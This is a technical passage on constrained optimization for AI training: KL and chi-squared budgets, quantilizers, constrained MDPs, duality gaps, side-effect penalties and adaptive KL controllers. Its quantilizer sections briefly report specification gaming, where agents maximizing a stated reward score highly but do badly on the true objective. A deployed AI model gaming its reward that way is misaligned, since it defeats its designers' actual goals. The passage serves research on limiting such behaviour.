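### One budget for all prompts, or one for each

A language model answers many prompts, and its designer can limit the divergence in two ways. A shared budget limits the average over prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\Vert\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x))\big] \le \varepsilon$$

A budget on the divergence averaged over prompts is one constraint, so it has one multiplier, β. The Lagrangian splits into a separate problem for each prompt, all with the same β. The optimal policy for each prompt is the baseline tilted by the reward, and the average divergence still falls strictly as β rises, at a rate equal to the average reward variance under these policies divided by β³. Relative entropy policy search likewise uses one multiplier, η, for all states.

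If the designer instead sets a budget for each prompt, each prompt has its own constraint and its own multiplier. Suppose half the prompts are the two-answer example and the other half are the same except that the good answer earns only 0.2 points.

| Restriction | High-reward prompts | Low-reward prompts | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 0.17 nats over all prompts | 0.33 nats, β = 0.5 | 0.02 nats, β = 0.5 | 0.50 |
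| 0.17 nats for each prompt | 0.17 nats, β = 0.77 | 0.17 nats, β = 0.15 | 0.47 |

With a budget shared across prompts, the agent diverges where it gains the most reward. The best policy under a shared budget gets at least as much reward as the best policy under separate budgets with the same average, because any policy that meets the separate budgets also meets the shared one. But a shared budget doesn't set a limit for each prompt, so if the reward for one kind of prompt is much larger, or wrongly appears to be, the agent will diverge most there.

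A single fixed coefficient therefore corresponds to a budget shared across prompts. A designer who wants the same limit on every prompt must use different coefficients for different prompts, and some of them may be zero. In the two-answer example, the divergence cannot exceed 0.693 nats, so a limit of 0.8 nats per prompt has no effect and the coefficient is zero. The unused 0.11 nats cannot go to another prompt.

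Some developers vary the coefficient on purpose. In *ARES*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about images and text. They set a KL coefficient based on the difficulty of the problem, then multiplied it by a factor below 1 during selected stretches where the model had been uncertain about what to write next. They describe this as allocating a "thinking budget", but they set the coefficients without fixing the resulting divergences. On four image-based math benchmarks, adding the varying KL coefficient to their standard training method raised average accuracy from 53.4% to 54.7%. Their comparison doesn't include a single coefficient tuned to give the same average divergence, so it does not show how much of the gain came from varying it.

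### Chi-squared divergence

KL divergence is only one way to measure distance from the baseline. Chi-squared divergence squares the relative change in each answer's probability and averages the squares under the baseline:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(w(y) - 1)^2\big], \qquad w(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The Lagrangian steps that produce exponential tilting also work here. Write the penalized problem in terms of the weights w, and let ν be the multiplier for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Apart from a constant, the Lagrangian is

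$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[\,w\,r - \beta\,(w-1)^2 - \nu\,w\,\big]$$

For each answer, this is a downward parabola in w. Its peak is where r − 2β(w − 1) − ν = 0. A probability cannot be negative, so if the peak lies below zero, the best permitted weight is zero. The solution is

$$w(y) = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 + \frac{r(y) - \nu}{2\beta}\right)$$

with ν chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. The weight grows linearly with the reward, whereas exponential tilting makes it grow exponentially. The policy also drops sufficiently bad answers altogether, which exponential tilting never does.

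While β is large enough to keep every answer, ν is the baseline's average reward and the divergence is σ₀²/(4β²). The frontier is then exactly a square root, v(ε) = E₀[r] + σ₀√ε. The policy starts to drop answers when β falls below half the difference between the average and the worst reward. Let m be the baseline probability of the answers that remain, and V their reward variance when we rescale their baseline probabilities to add up to 1. In that case,

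$$\chi^2 = \frac{1}{m} - 1 + \frac{m V}{4\beta^2}, \qquad \frac{d\chi^2}{d\beta} = -\frac{m V}{2\beta^3}$$

The second formula holds between the points where answers drop out, and the divergence has no jumps at those points. As with KL, the divergence strictly decreases as β rises, as long as the remaining answers differ in reward.

The difference is at the ceiling, the largest useful divergence. In the two-answer example, the good answer has probability 0.5 + 0.125/β, which reaches 1 at β = 0.25, where the divergence reaches its ceiling of 1. Any smaller coefficient gives the same policy, so all coefficients from 0 to 0.25 match a budget of 1. The frontier has a kink there, with a slope of 0.25 on the left and zero on the right. A finite list of answers always produces such a kink, because the policy gives only the best answers once β is at or below half their combined baseline probability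 times the reward gap to the next best. Each budget below the ceiling still has exactly one matching coefficient.

### A cap on the probability ratio

KL and chi-squared divergence are both averages, so neither puts a fixed limit on how much more likely a rare answer can become. The box-carrying robot that raised its chance of toppling the vase from one in a thousand to one in a hundred diverged by only 0.014 nats. A designer who worries about rare disasters can cap the ratio itself:

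$$\pi(y) \le \frac{\pi_0(y)}{q} \quad \text{for every } y$$

where q is a number between 0 and 1. If q is 0.1, no answer may become more than ten times as likely as it was under the baseline. If q is 0.2, the robot may topple the vase in at most one run out of two hundred.

The best policy gives the answer with the highest utility (the reward) as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The last answer gets whatever probability remains, which may be less than its cap. These answers together have probability q under the baseline, so the policy samples from the baseline's best fraction q. No policy within the cap can do better, because moving probability to lower-ranked answers cannot raise the average utility.

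Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named such an agent a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced her proposal as a compromise between imitating people and maximizing utility, with the actions a human would be likely to take as a possible baseline. "Quantilizers maximize expected utility subject to a conservative cost constraint", the title of her September 2015 post, describes the constrained optimum (listed on GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* page).

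The cap has a shadow price as well. Let c = 1/q be the largest permitted ratio, and let u(s) be the utility at the bottom of the baseline's best fraction s. The average utility of the best fraction 1/c, which is the frontier, and its slope are

$$v(c) = c \int_0^{1/c} u(s)\, ds, \qquad v'(c) = q\,\big(\text{mean utility of the best fraction } q - u(q)\big)$$

Raising the cap by a small amount Δ adds a total probability of qΔ to the answers in the best fraction. That probability comes from answers at the threshold u(q), so each unit of it gains the difference between the mean of the best fraction and the threshold.

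Suppose the baseline's utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, and q is 0.1. The best tenth has a mean utility of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.9, so the matching coefficient is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The frontier is v(c) = 1 − 1/(2c). Its slope, 1/(2c²), is also 0.005 at c = 10. Raising the cap from 10 to 11 raises the mean utility by about 0.0045.

This quantilizer has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3 nats. Exponential tilting with the same divergence has a mean utility of about 0.963 and makes the very best answers about 27 times as likely as before. The quantilizer's mean utility is 0.013 lower, but it makes those answers only 10 times as likely.

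With uniform utilities, every cap above 1 has exactly one matching coefficient. With a finite list of answers, no stretch of the frontier is strictly concave. While the threshold stays within one answer, the price does not change, so the frontier consists of straight stretches joined by kinks. The two-answer example has a single stretch between the smallest possible cap, 1, and the largest useful one, 2. Its price is 0.5 throughout:

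| Probability of the good answer | KL budget and coefficient | Chi-squared budget and coefficient | Ratio cap and coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.02, β = 2.47 | 0.04, β = 1.25 | 1.2, 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.37, β = 0.46 | 0.64, β = 0.31 | 1.8, 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.64, β = 0.22 | 0.96, β = 0.26 | 1.98, 0.5 |

With a coefficient of 0.49 points per unit of the largest ratio, the agent always gives the good answer, and at 0.51 it copies the baseline. Tuning the coefficient cannot keep the agent between these two behaviors, as is true on any straight stretch of the reward-divergence curve.

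### Why cap the ratio?

The cap also limits costs that the designer has not thought of. If no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, then no non-negative cost can have an expected value above 1/q times its expected value under the baseline. As MIRI notes, the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that of relying on the baseline, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most a hundred times. Conversely, if a policy gives some action more than 1/q times its baseline probability, a cost that falls on that action alone exceeds the limit. The ratio cap is therefore equivalent to a separate budget for every possible non-negative cost, each set at 1/q times that cost's expected value under the baseline.

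This gives the coefficient a practical meaning. Suppose that the utility function leaves out some costs, and the designer knows only that they are never negative and average at most k under the baseline. In the worst case, all of them fall on the actions whose probability rose the most, so the guaranteed score is

$$\text{mean utility} - k \cdot \frac{1}{q}$$

This is a penalized problem with coefficient k on the largest ratio. With uniform utilities, q = 0.1 is the best choice when k is 0.005. If k is 0.5 or more, the agent should imitate the baseline.

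Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee and shows how much it depends on what the utility function leaves out. The guarantee requires a limit on how much the omitted part of the designer's goal can raise the score, but not on how much it can lower the score. If neither is limited, only imitating the demonstrations has a guarantee. If only the decrease is limited, either imitation or plain maximization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer in between.

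Carey also tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, using human demonstrations as the baseline. Agents that maximized the stated reward got high stated scores but did badly on the true objective, and the quantilizers beat them on all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation on a task where a one-legged robot hops forward, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one that met the conditions of the guarantee. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on the top-ranked demonstrations, so they only approximated the policy in the theorem. The tests support a cap over unrestricted maximization, but they are weak evidence that a cap improves on imitating the baseline.

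Repeated decisions are harder for quantilizers, as MIRI acknowledges. One reason is that probability ratios multiply. If an agent makes three independent decisions with a cap of 10 on each ratio, some sequences can become 1,000 times as likely as under the baseline. KL divergences add, so three independent decisions at 0.33 nats each total 0.99 nats.

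## Does the match hold when costs add up over many steps?

Most of the examples so far involve a single choice with a known reward and cost. When an agent acts for hundreds of steps, its costs add up, and its early actions determine which choices it faces later. A budget then limits the average total cost. Coefficients still match budgets in this setting because the duality gap is zero, as long as the agent may randomize and the rules of its environment are fixed. But one coefficient may match a wide range of budgets, so an agent trained with it may have an average cost far from the budget the designer wanted.

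### Constrained MDPs

A constrained MDP has states s, actions a, a distribution μ over starting states, and probabilities P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. Each step brings a reward r(s,a) and a cost c(s,a), and a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks both as time passes. The agent solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

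The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes a constrained MDP as an ordinary decision process with several reward functions, where one sets the goal and the others limit which policies are allowed.

The standard reference is Altman's textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) recall that the best policy may have to randomize, which is never necessary without constraints, and that its action probabilities need only depend on the current state.

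### Two ways to average policies

Suppose a robot earns one point if it passes through two doors in a row. It passes through the first door with probability p and, if it gets that far, the second with probability q. Without discounting, its expected return is pq.

This return is not concave in the policy's action probabilities. A robot that enters every door earns 1, and a robot that enters none earns 0. If we average their action probabilities, the new robot enters each door with probability 0.5 and earns 0.25 in expectation. A concave function would give at least 0.5, the average of the two returns. So the standard theorems about convex problems don't apply directly to optimizing over action probabilities.

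A robot that tosses a coin at the start and follows one of the two policies for the whole run earns 0.5. A robot without a memory can match it by entering the first door half the time and always entering the second. Only the policy that enters every door reaches the second one, so only its choice should count there.

The occupancy measure does this weighting automatically. It records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action, with later visits discounted:

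$$\rho_{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. Reward and cost are linear in these entries:

$$R(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} \rho_{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a), \qquad C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} \rho_{\pi}(s,a)\, c(s,a)$$

A table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy if it satisfies one equation per state:

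$$\sum_{a} \rho(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \rho(s,a)$$

The left side is how often the agent is in state s′. The right side is how often it starts there plus how often it arrives from elsewhere. These equations are linear, so the average of two solutions is another solution. We can then read off the policy by dividing each entry by the total for its state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \rho(s,a')}$$

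For the two robots, averaging the occupancy measures gives exactly the policy that enters the first door half the time and always enters the second door.

### The zero-gap theorem

Paternain and colleagues prove that a constrained MDP has no duality gap if its rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds. Their theorem covers continuous states and actions and any number of constraints. The proof for a single cost budget goes as follows.

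We can exchange the infinite sum over time with the average over runs because rewards are bounded. This makes the return a linear function of the occupancy measure, even when the states are continuous. The set of occupancy measures is also convex. With finitely many states and actions, this follows from the linear equations above. For the continuous case, Paternain and colleagues cite an earlier theorem.

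Now take two budgets, d₁ and d₂, and let π₁ and π₂ be the best policies for them. Mix their occupancy measures with weights α and 1 − α, and let π_α be the policy of the mixture. By linearity,

$$C(\pi_\alpha) = \alpha\, C(\pi_1) + (1-\alpha)\, C(\pi_2) \;\le\; \alpha d_1 + (1-\alpha) d_2$$

$$R(\pi_\alpha) = \alpha\, v(d_1) + (1-\alpha)\, v(d_2)$$

The mixed policy fits the mixed budget, so the best policy for that budget earns at least as much:

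$$v\big(\alpha d_1 + (1-\alpha) d_2\big) \;\ge\; \alpha\, v(d_1) + (1-\alpha)\, v(d_2)$$

The frontier is therefore concave, so a line touches it at the budget d and no policy lies above that line. Under Slater's condition, the line is not vertical, so its slope is a finite coefficient λ. The dual bound g(λ) then equals v(d), so the duality gap is zero.

The proof holds even if the return is not concave in the policy, but it assumes that the set of policies contains every mixture of its members. Neural networks with limited capacity violate this assumption.

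### Straight stretches and kinks

Bai and colleagues write the budgeted problem as a linear program when there are finitely many states and actions. The duality gap is therefore zero whenever some policy meets the budget, even if no policy stays strictly below it.

The frontier of a finite constrained MDP consists of straight segments that meet at kinks. Each kink corresponds to one of the finitely many deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A one-to-one match between penalty coefficients and cost budgets fails both on the segments and at the kinks, so a finite constrained MDP never has one, even though its duality gap is zero. If the problem has millions of deterministic policies, the segments may be too short for this to matter in practice.

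It matters a lot for the three policies with costs 0, 3 and 8 and rewards 2, 4 and 10. When the agent had to commit to one of them, no coefficient matched a budget of 3, and the duality gap was 1. An agent that may randomize can choose the cautious policy in five-eighths of its runs and the bold one in three-eighths:

$$C = \tfrac{3}{8} \cdot 8 = 3, \qquad R = \tfrac{5}{8} \cdot 2 + \tfrac{3}{8} \cdot 10 = 5$$

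This reaches the dual bound of 5 and closes the gap. But the frontier is now a straight line of slope 1, so every budget between 0 and 8 has the same coefficient, λ = 1. The cautious policy, the bold policy and all mixtures of the two tie at that coefficient, so training could return any of them.

Paternain and colleagues conclude from their theorem that coefficients and budgets produce the same trade-offs. This is true of the numerical values on the trade-off frontier, but two years later the same four researchers published an example in which knowing the right coefficients does not help identify the right policy.

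### The monitoring problem

The example comes from Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent moves among three states, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂. From either of those it may stay or return to R₀, but it cannot go directly from one to the other. It has to spend at least a third of its time in R₁ and a third in R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀. (In terms of cost budgets, the time spent outside R₁ may not exceed two-thirds, and likewise for R₂. The problem uses long-run averages in place of discounted sums.)

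The agent does best by spending a third of its time in each state, since R₁ and R₂ together take up two-thirds. It achieves this by choosing between its two options with equal probability at every step.

We now replace the two requirements with rewards. At each step, the agent earns 1 point in R₀, λ₁ points in R₁ and λ₂ points in R₂.

| Multipliers | What the agent does | Share of time in R₀ | Requirements met? |
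|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Returns to R₀ at every opportunity | One half | No |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stays in R₁ forever | None | No |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stays in R₂ forever | None | No |
| Both exactly 1 | Anything | Anything up to one half | Only by luck |

The remaining ties do not help. If the multipliers are equal and above 1, the agent settles in one of the two regions and avoids R₀. If one is exactly 1 and the other is lower, the agent never needs to visit the region with the lower multiplier.

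The dual problem still gives the correct value. With both multipliers at 1, every step earns 1 point minus a third of a point for each of the two requirements. The dual bound is therefore 1/3, which is the best achievable share of time in R₀. But every policy attains this score, so knowing the multipliers doesn't help find the coin-tossing policy.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that the best constrained policies are always among the maximizers of the Lagrangian at the best multiplier, but other policies may be too. They expect this to be common, because an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic solution, while a constrained problem often has only random ones. When the constrained problem requires randomness, the Lagrangian must therefore have several maximizers. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) reach a related conclusion in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*. They show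 that a reward that stays fixed over time cannot express goals that are convex functions of how often the agent visits each state and action, a class that includes constrained MDPs.

### Making the multiplier part of the state

An agent can also solve the monitoring problem without randomizing, by repeating the cycle R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂, so that it spends a third of its time in each state. It has to remember where it is in the cycle, because it leaves R₀ for a different region each time.

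The remedy of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues provides a similar memory. During training, the agent receives the multipliers as inputs alongside the state of the environment, and learns to maximize the weighted reward for many values of the multipliers. After training, dual ascent keeps updating the multipliers every few steps while the agent acts. It raises the multiplier of a region the agent has visited too little and lowers the multiplier of one it has visited more than necessary. Except that it cannot be negative, each multiplier is proportional to the agent's accumulated shortfall of time in that region. When the shortfall grows large enough, the agent goes to that region.

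This procedure provably meets all the requirements in the long run with probability one. Its average reward falls short of the optimum by at most ηB²/2, where η is the step size of dual ascent and B is the largest difference between a region's reward in one step and its required average. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds all the requirements, that rewards are bounded, and that the rewards collected between updates give an unbiased estimate of the current policy's average.

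In the simulation of the three-state problem, the agent switches between always leaving R₁ and always staying there. It spends one-third of its time in R₁ when averaged over all ten-step stretches, but not exactly one-third in any single stretch. Stopping the multipliers at any point would therefore leave an agent that fails the task.

In a larger version of the test, an agent moved around a square and had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps each. The requirements added up to only half the agent's time, and the task had no other reward to maximize. The test is good evidence that the method satisfies constraints, but it doesn't show how much reward the method gives up to do so.

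A designer who wants one fixed policy can instead average the policies that dual ascent produces. With neural networks, this means storing all of them, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider impractical. Bai and colleagues avoid the problem by searching over occupancy measures. Their algorithm averages the measures it finds and converts the result into a single policy. They also tighten each constraint slightly, so that an approximate solution still satisfies the original constraint. But the algorithm stores a number for every state-action pair, which limits it to small problems.

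### How a KL penalty restores a unique policy

If the Lagrangian has only one maximizer, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note, that maximizer is the best constrained policy. A KL penalty guarantees this. Suppose that, besides the charge λ for cost, the agent pays β times its divergence from a baseline policy at every step. In terms of the occupancy measure, the accumulated divergence is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a) \log \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\rho(s)\,\pi_0(a \mid s)}, \qquad \rho(s) = \sum_{a'} \rho(s,a')$$

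The divergence is convex in the occupancy measure, so a mixture of two occupancy measures never has more divergence than the average of their divergences. It has strictly less if the two policies behave differently in a state that both visit. Two policies that tie for the best penalized score can therefore differ only in states that neither reaches, because otherwise their mixture would score higher than both. The best policy is again an exponential tilt of the baseline, with the long-term value of each action in place of its immediate reward.

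The zero-gap proof also holds for a budget on accumulated divergence, because of the same convexity. In the step that mixes two policies, the proof only requires that the mixture's divergence be at most the average of the two policies' divergences, and convexity guarantees this.

Take the cautious and bold policies again, and suppose the baseline chooses each of them half the time. With β = 1, the cost now changes smoothly with the coefficient:

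| λ | Probability of the bold policy | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4 | 6 |
| 1.064 | 0.375 | 3 | 5 |
| 1.1 | 0.31 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Each budget strictly between 0 and 8 now has its own λ. If β is 0.1, the same costs occur at coefficients ten times closer to 1, so a small KL penalty makes the match unique but requires λ to be set precisely.

The penalty can also lower the reward. If the baseline chooses all three policies equally often, the best agent with β = 1 and a budget of 3 sometimes follows the middle policy, and its reward falls from 5 to about 4.84.

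An entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for being unpredictable, has the same effect. If every state has the same number of actions, the bonus equals, up to a constant, a KL penalty whose baseline policy chooses all actions equally often. In the monitoring problem, an entropy bonus of any size selects the coin-tossing policy when both multipliers are 1, but only because the most random policy happens to be the best one there.

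### Deterministic policies

Engineers may want a deterministic policy because it is easier to test. The zero-gap theorem does not apply under this restriction, because a mixture of two deterministic policies is usually random. For the three policies, the gap is 1 again. In the monitoring problem, a deterministic agent without memory always leaves R₀ for the same region, so it cannot meet both requirements.

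### Uncertain dynamics

The theorem also assumes that the transition probabilities are fixed. A robust constrained MDP instead allows them to vary within some range, which might suit a robot whose motors may wear out. The policy must stay within its budget under the probabilities in that range that are worst for cost, and earn as much reward as possible under those that are worst for reward.

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, explain why the usual proof fails. The worst dynamics for reward may differ from the worst dynamics for cost. The Lagrangian then adds returns from two environments, and no single occupancy measure describes both.

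*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap. An agent starts in state s₀ and earns one point for each step it spends there, with a discount factor of 0.5. It can stay or try to move to s₁, from which it always returns. The attempt fails with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The constraint requires a minimum discounted amount of time in s₁. The worst case for reward is that attempts usually succeed, while the worst case for the constraint is that they usually fail.

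The gap of 21/22 that Ma and colleagues report cannot be right, because they require a discounted time of 1 in s₁ and no policy can guarantee more than 2/9. In their figures, the dual bound is also below the optimum, which violates weak duality. If the requirement is lowered to 0.1, their formulas give a valid example. The best policy then tries to leave with probability 0.42 and guarantees a reward of 1.727. The dual bound is 1.755, so the gap is about 0.027, or 1.6% of the reward.

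Choosing randomly between two policies at the start of each run closes this gap. If the agent always tries to leave in 45% of its runs and always stays in the others, it guarantees 1.755 and still meets the requirement. With fixed dynamics, some memoryless policy would do equally well. Here no single memoryless policy does, because the agent would have to try to leave with probability 0.37 if attempts fail a quarter of the time and 0.42 if they fail three-quarters of the time.

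According to Ma and colleagues, *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) obtains a zero duality gap by letting the agent draw a deterministic policy at random at the start of each round. They object that this changes the problem, since the usual definition has the agent randomize at each step. The change may be harmless if the designer can accept a random choice of policy before each run.

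Even with a zero gap, robust problems can be hard to solve. Kitamura and colleagues constructed a case with only two possible environments in which the reward and cost gradients cancel out at a bad policy, so gradient-based training gets stuck there. They proposed an algorithm that follows one gradient at a time and claimed that it always finds a nearly optimal policy. An erratum to the paper withdraws that claim and reports a later proof that the problem is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm solves every case. Ma and colleagues also do without a multiplier. Their algorithm reduces the constraint violation when there is one and increases the reward otherwise, but its guarantee includes an error that grows with the range of possible dynamics.

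### Side-effect penalties as accumulated costs

The theorem applies to a side-effect penalty if the penalty is a sum of bounded per-step costs, each depending only on the current state and action. Two well-known penalties have this form, though one may need a larger state.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed, charges the agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals. The designer picks a set of auxiliary reward functions, and for each one the agent estimates Qᵢ(s,a), the reward it could collect if it took action a now and then pursued only that goal. The cost of an action is the average change compared with doing nothing:

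$$c(s,a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\, Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\text{no action}) \,\big|$$

Once the estimates are fixed, this is an ordinary per-step cost. Doing nothing costs zero, so Slater's condition holds for every positive budget. While the agent is still learning the estimates, the cost function changes, and the matching coefficient changes with it.

Relative reachability, by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, penalizes the agent for making states harder to reach than they would be from a baseline state. If the baseline is the starting state, the cost depends only on the current state. If the baseline is the state that would have resulted from doing nothing in the last step, the cost depends on the last state, the last action and the state that followed. Averaging over the possible next states turns this into a per-step cost as well. But if the baseline is the state the world would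 be in had the agent never acted, the current state doesn't contain enough information to determine the cost. The designer has to add the baseline state to it, and then the theorem applies.

The choice of baseline also changes what a budget allows. Suppose a robot breaks a vase at step 3, which permanently reduces reachability by 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot incurs a cost of 0.1 at every step from then on, for a discounted total of 0.73. If the baseline is the last step, it incurs the cost only once, for a discounted total of 0.073. A budget of 0.5 would therefore forbid breaking the vase under the starting-state baseline but allow it under the last-step baseline.

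For both penalties, the designer can therefore replace the coefficient with a budget on total impact without creating a duality gap. This budget would still limit only the average impact across runs, not the impact of any single run. In practice, designers usually set the coefficient by hand.

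## How do adaptive KL controllers find the coefficient?

A designer who starts with a KL budget has to find the coefficient that goes with it. Trial and error can take many full training runs. An adaptive controller searches during a single run, by applying dual ascent or a similar rule to the divergence measured after each policy update. (Most papers still call the adapted multiplier the KL coefficient.)

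### The slope of the dual function is the slack

The best multiplier minimizes the dual function g(λ), so we need its slope. Let π_λ be the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian at λ. The same policy is available at any other multiplier λ′, which gives

$$g(\lambda') \;\ge\; L(\pi_\lambda, \lambda') \;=\; g(\lambda) + \big(d - C(\pi_\lambda)\big)\,(\lambda' - \lambda)$$

The right side is a straight line that touches g at λ and never rises above it. So if g has a single slope at λ, that slope is the slack, d − C(π_λ). A small step downhill adds η(C(π_λ) − d) to λ, which is the update used in dual ascent. If the result is negative, the update sets λ to zero, because a negative multiplier would reward the agent for incurring cost.

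Measuring the cost of π_λ is enough to compute the update. How π_λ changes with λ doesn't matter, because π_λ already maximizes the Lagrangian, so a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on g. The same rule works for a KL budget. In the example with two equally likely answers, the tilted policy at β = 1 has a divergence of 0.11 nats. With a budget of 0.33 nats and η = 1, the first update lowers β to 0.78, and the fifth brings it to 0.50, close to the value that matches the budget.

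### Why the policy should learn faster than the multiplier

The slope formula assumes that the policy has already adapted to the current multiplier, but during training it usually hasn't. If the multiplier has just risen to the right value but the policy is still adjusting, the measured cost is still too high, so the next update raises the multiplier past that value.

Convergence proofs deal with this by using two timescales. Both step sizes shrink over time, but the multiplier's shrinks faster. The usual conditions are

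$$\sum_k \eta_k = \infty, \qquad \sum_k \eta_k^2 < \infty, \qquad \frac{\eta_k^{\text{multiplier}}}{\eta_k^{\text{policy}}} \to 0$$

The first two conditions apply to each step size. The first lets the updates travel any distance, and the second makes random errors average out. The third makes the multiplier almost stationary compared with the policy. For example, if the policy's step size is k^(−0.6) and the multiplier's is 1/k, then after 1,000 updates the multiplier's step size is about one-sixteenth of the policy's.

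Many algorithms also train a critic, a network that estimates the policy's long-term reward and cost. The critic has to learn faster than both the policy and the multiplier. The proof in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* treats the policy and the multiplier as constant while the critic learns, then treats the critic as fully trained and the multiplier as constant while the policy learns. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same order.

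These proofs usually guarantee only a locally optimal policy, as in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015). *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) claims convergence to the optimal solution under Slater's condition and several other assumptions. This claim can hold only if the faster updates find the best policy for every multiplier, which gradient training of a neural network doesn't guarantee.

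The designer also has to decide which data to use for updating the multipliers. In preliminary experiments for *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), very frequent updates on a large set of samples, some of them from older policies, led to significant overshoot. Using only a few fresh samples gives a noisy estimate of the cost, while waiting for many slows training. The same work trains separate critics for the reward and for each cost, so that changing a multiplier doesn't change what any critic has to predict.

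### PPO's controller and Ziegler's

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced one of the two classic KL controllers as a variant of their method, PPO. They argued that it is hard to choose one β that works well across problems, or even throughout a single training run. Their controller has a target divergence for each policy update and compares it with the measured divergence D:

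- If D is less than the target divided by 1.5, halve β.
- If D is more than 1.5 times the target, double β.
- Otherwise leave β unchanged.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared adaptive and fixed KL coefficients on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs per task. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The best adaptive setting averaged 0.74 and the best fixed coefficient 0.72. With so few runs, this is weak evidence that adapting the coefficient helps. A third variant, which removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than about 20% per update, scored 0.82 and became the main version of PPO.

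The other classic controller comes from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended up with quite different divergences, which made the models hard to compare. Exact tilting would give the same divergence every time, as long as the reward was the same. The differences must therefore come from incomplete training, or from differences between the learned reward models. To remove them, Ziegler and colleagues used this rule for some of their experiments:

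$$e = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL} - \varepsilon}{\varepsilon},\; -0.2,\; 0.2\right), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\, e)$$

The error e is the relative deviation of the KL divergence from its target ε, clipped to ±20%. The target was 6 nats when training a model to write vivid descriptions and 10 nats for positive sentiment. Summarization models were trained with fixed coefficients instead, 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts.

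The two controllers enforce different budgets:

| | Schulman and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence measured from | The policy before the latest update | The original language model |
| Order in the KL divergence | Old policy first | New policy first |
| Targets | 0.003 to 0.03 nats | 6 or 10 nats per 24-token continuation |
| Change in β per update | None, half or double | At most 2% |

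PPO's target limits how much the policy changes in each update, but PPO's controller would not detect how far the policy has moved from where it started, as Ziegler's would. Suppose a robot draws its action from a bell curve with a fixed spread, and each update shifts the curve in the same direction by 0.01 nats, or about 0.14 standard deviations. After 100 updates, the curve has moved about 14 standard deviations. Because KL divergence grows with the square of the shift, the policy is then 100 nats from where it started, not the 1 nat found by adding up the updates.

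### A dual step in log β

Without the clipping, and with K in place of 0.1, Ziegler's rule can be rewritten as

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \frac{K \beta}{\varepsilon}\,(\mathrm{KL} - \varepsilon)$$

This is the dual update with a step size proportional to β. Since log(1 + x) is close to x when x is small, each update changes log β by about K times the relative error, whatever the current value of β. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power converters, makes the step in log β exact:

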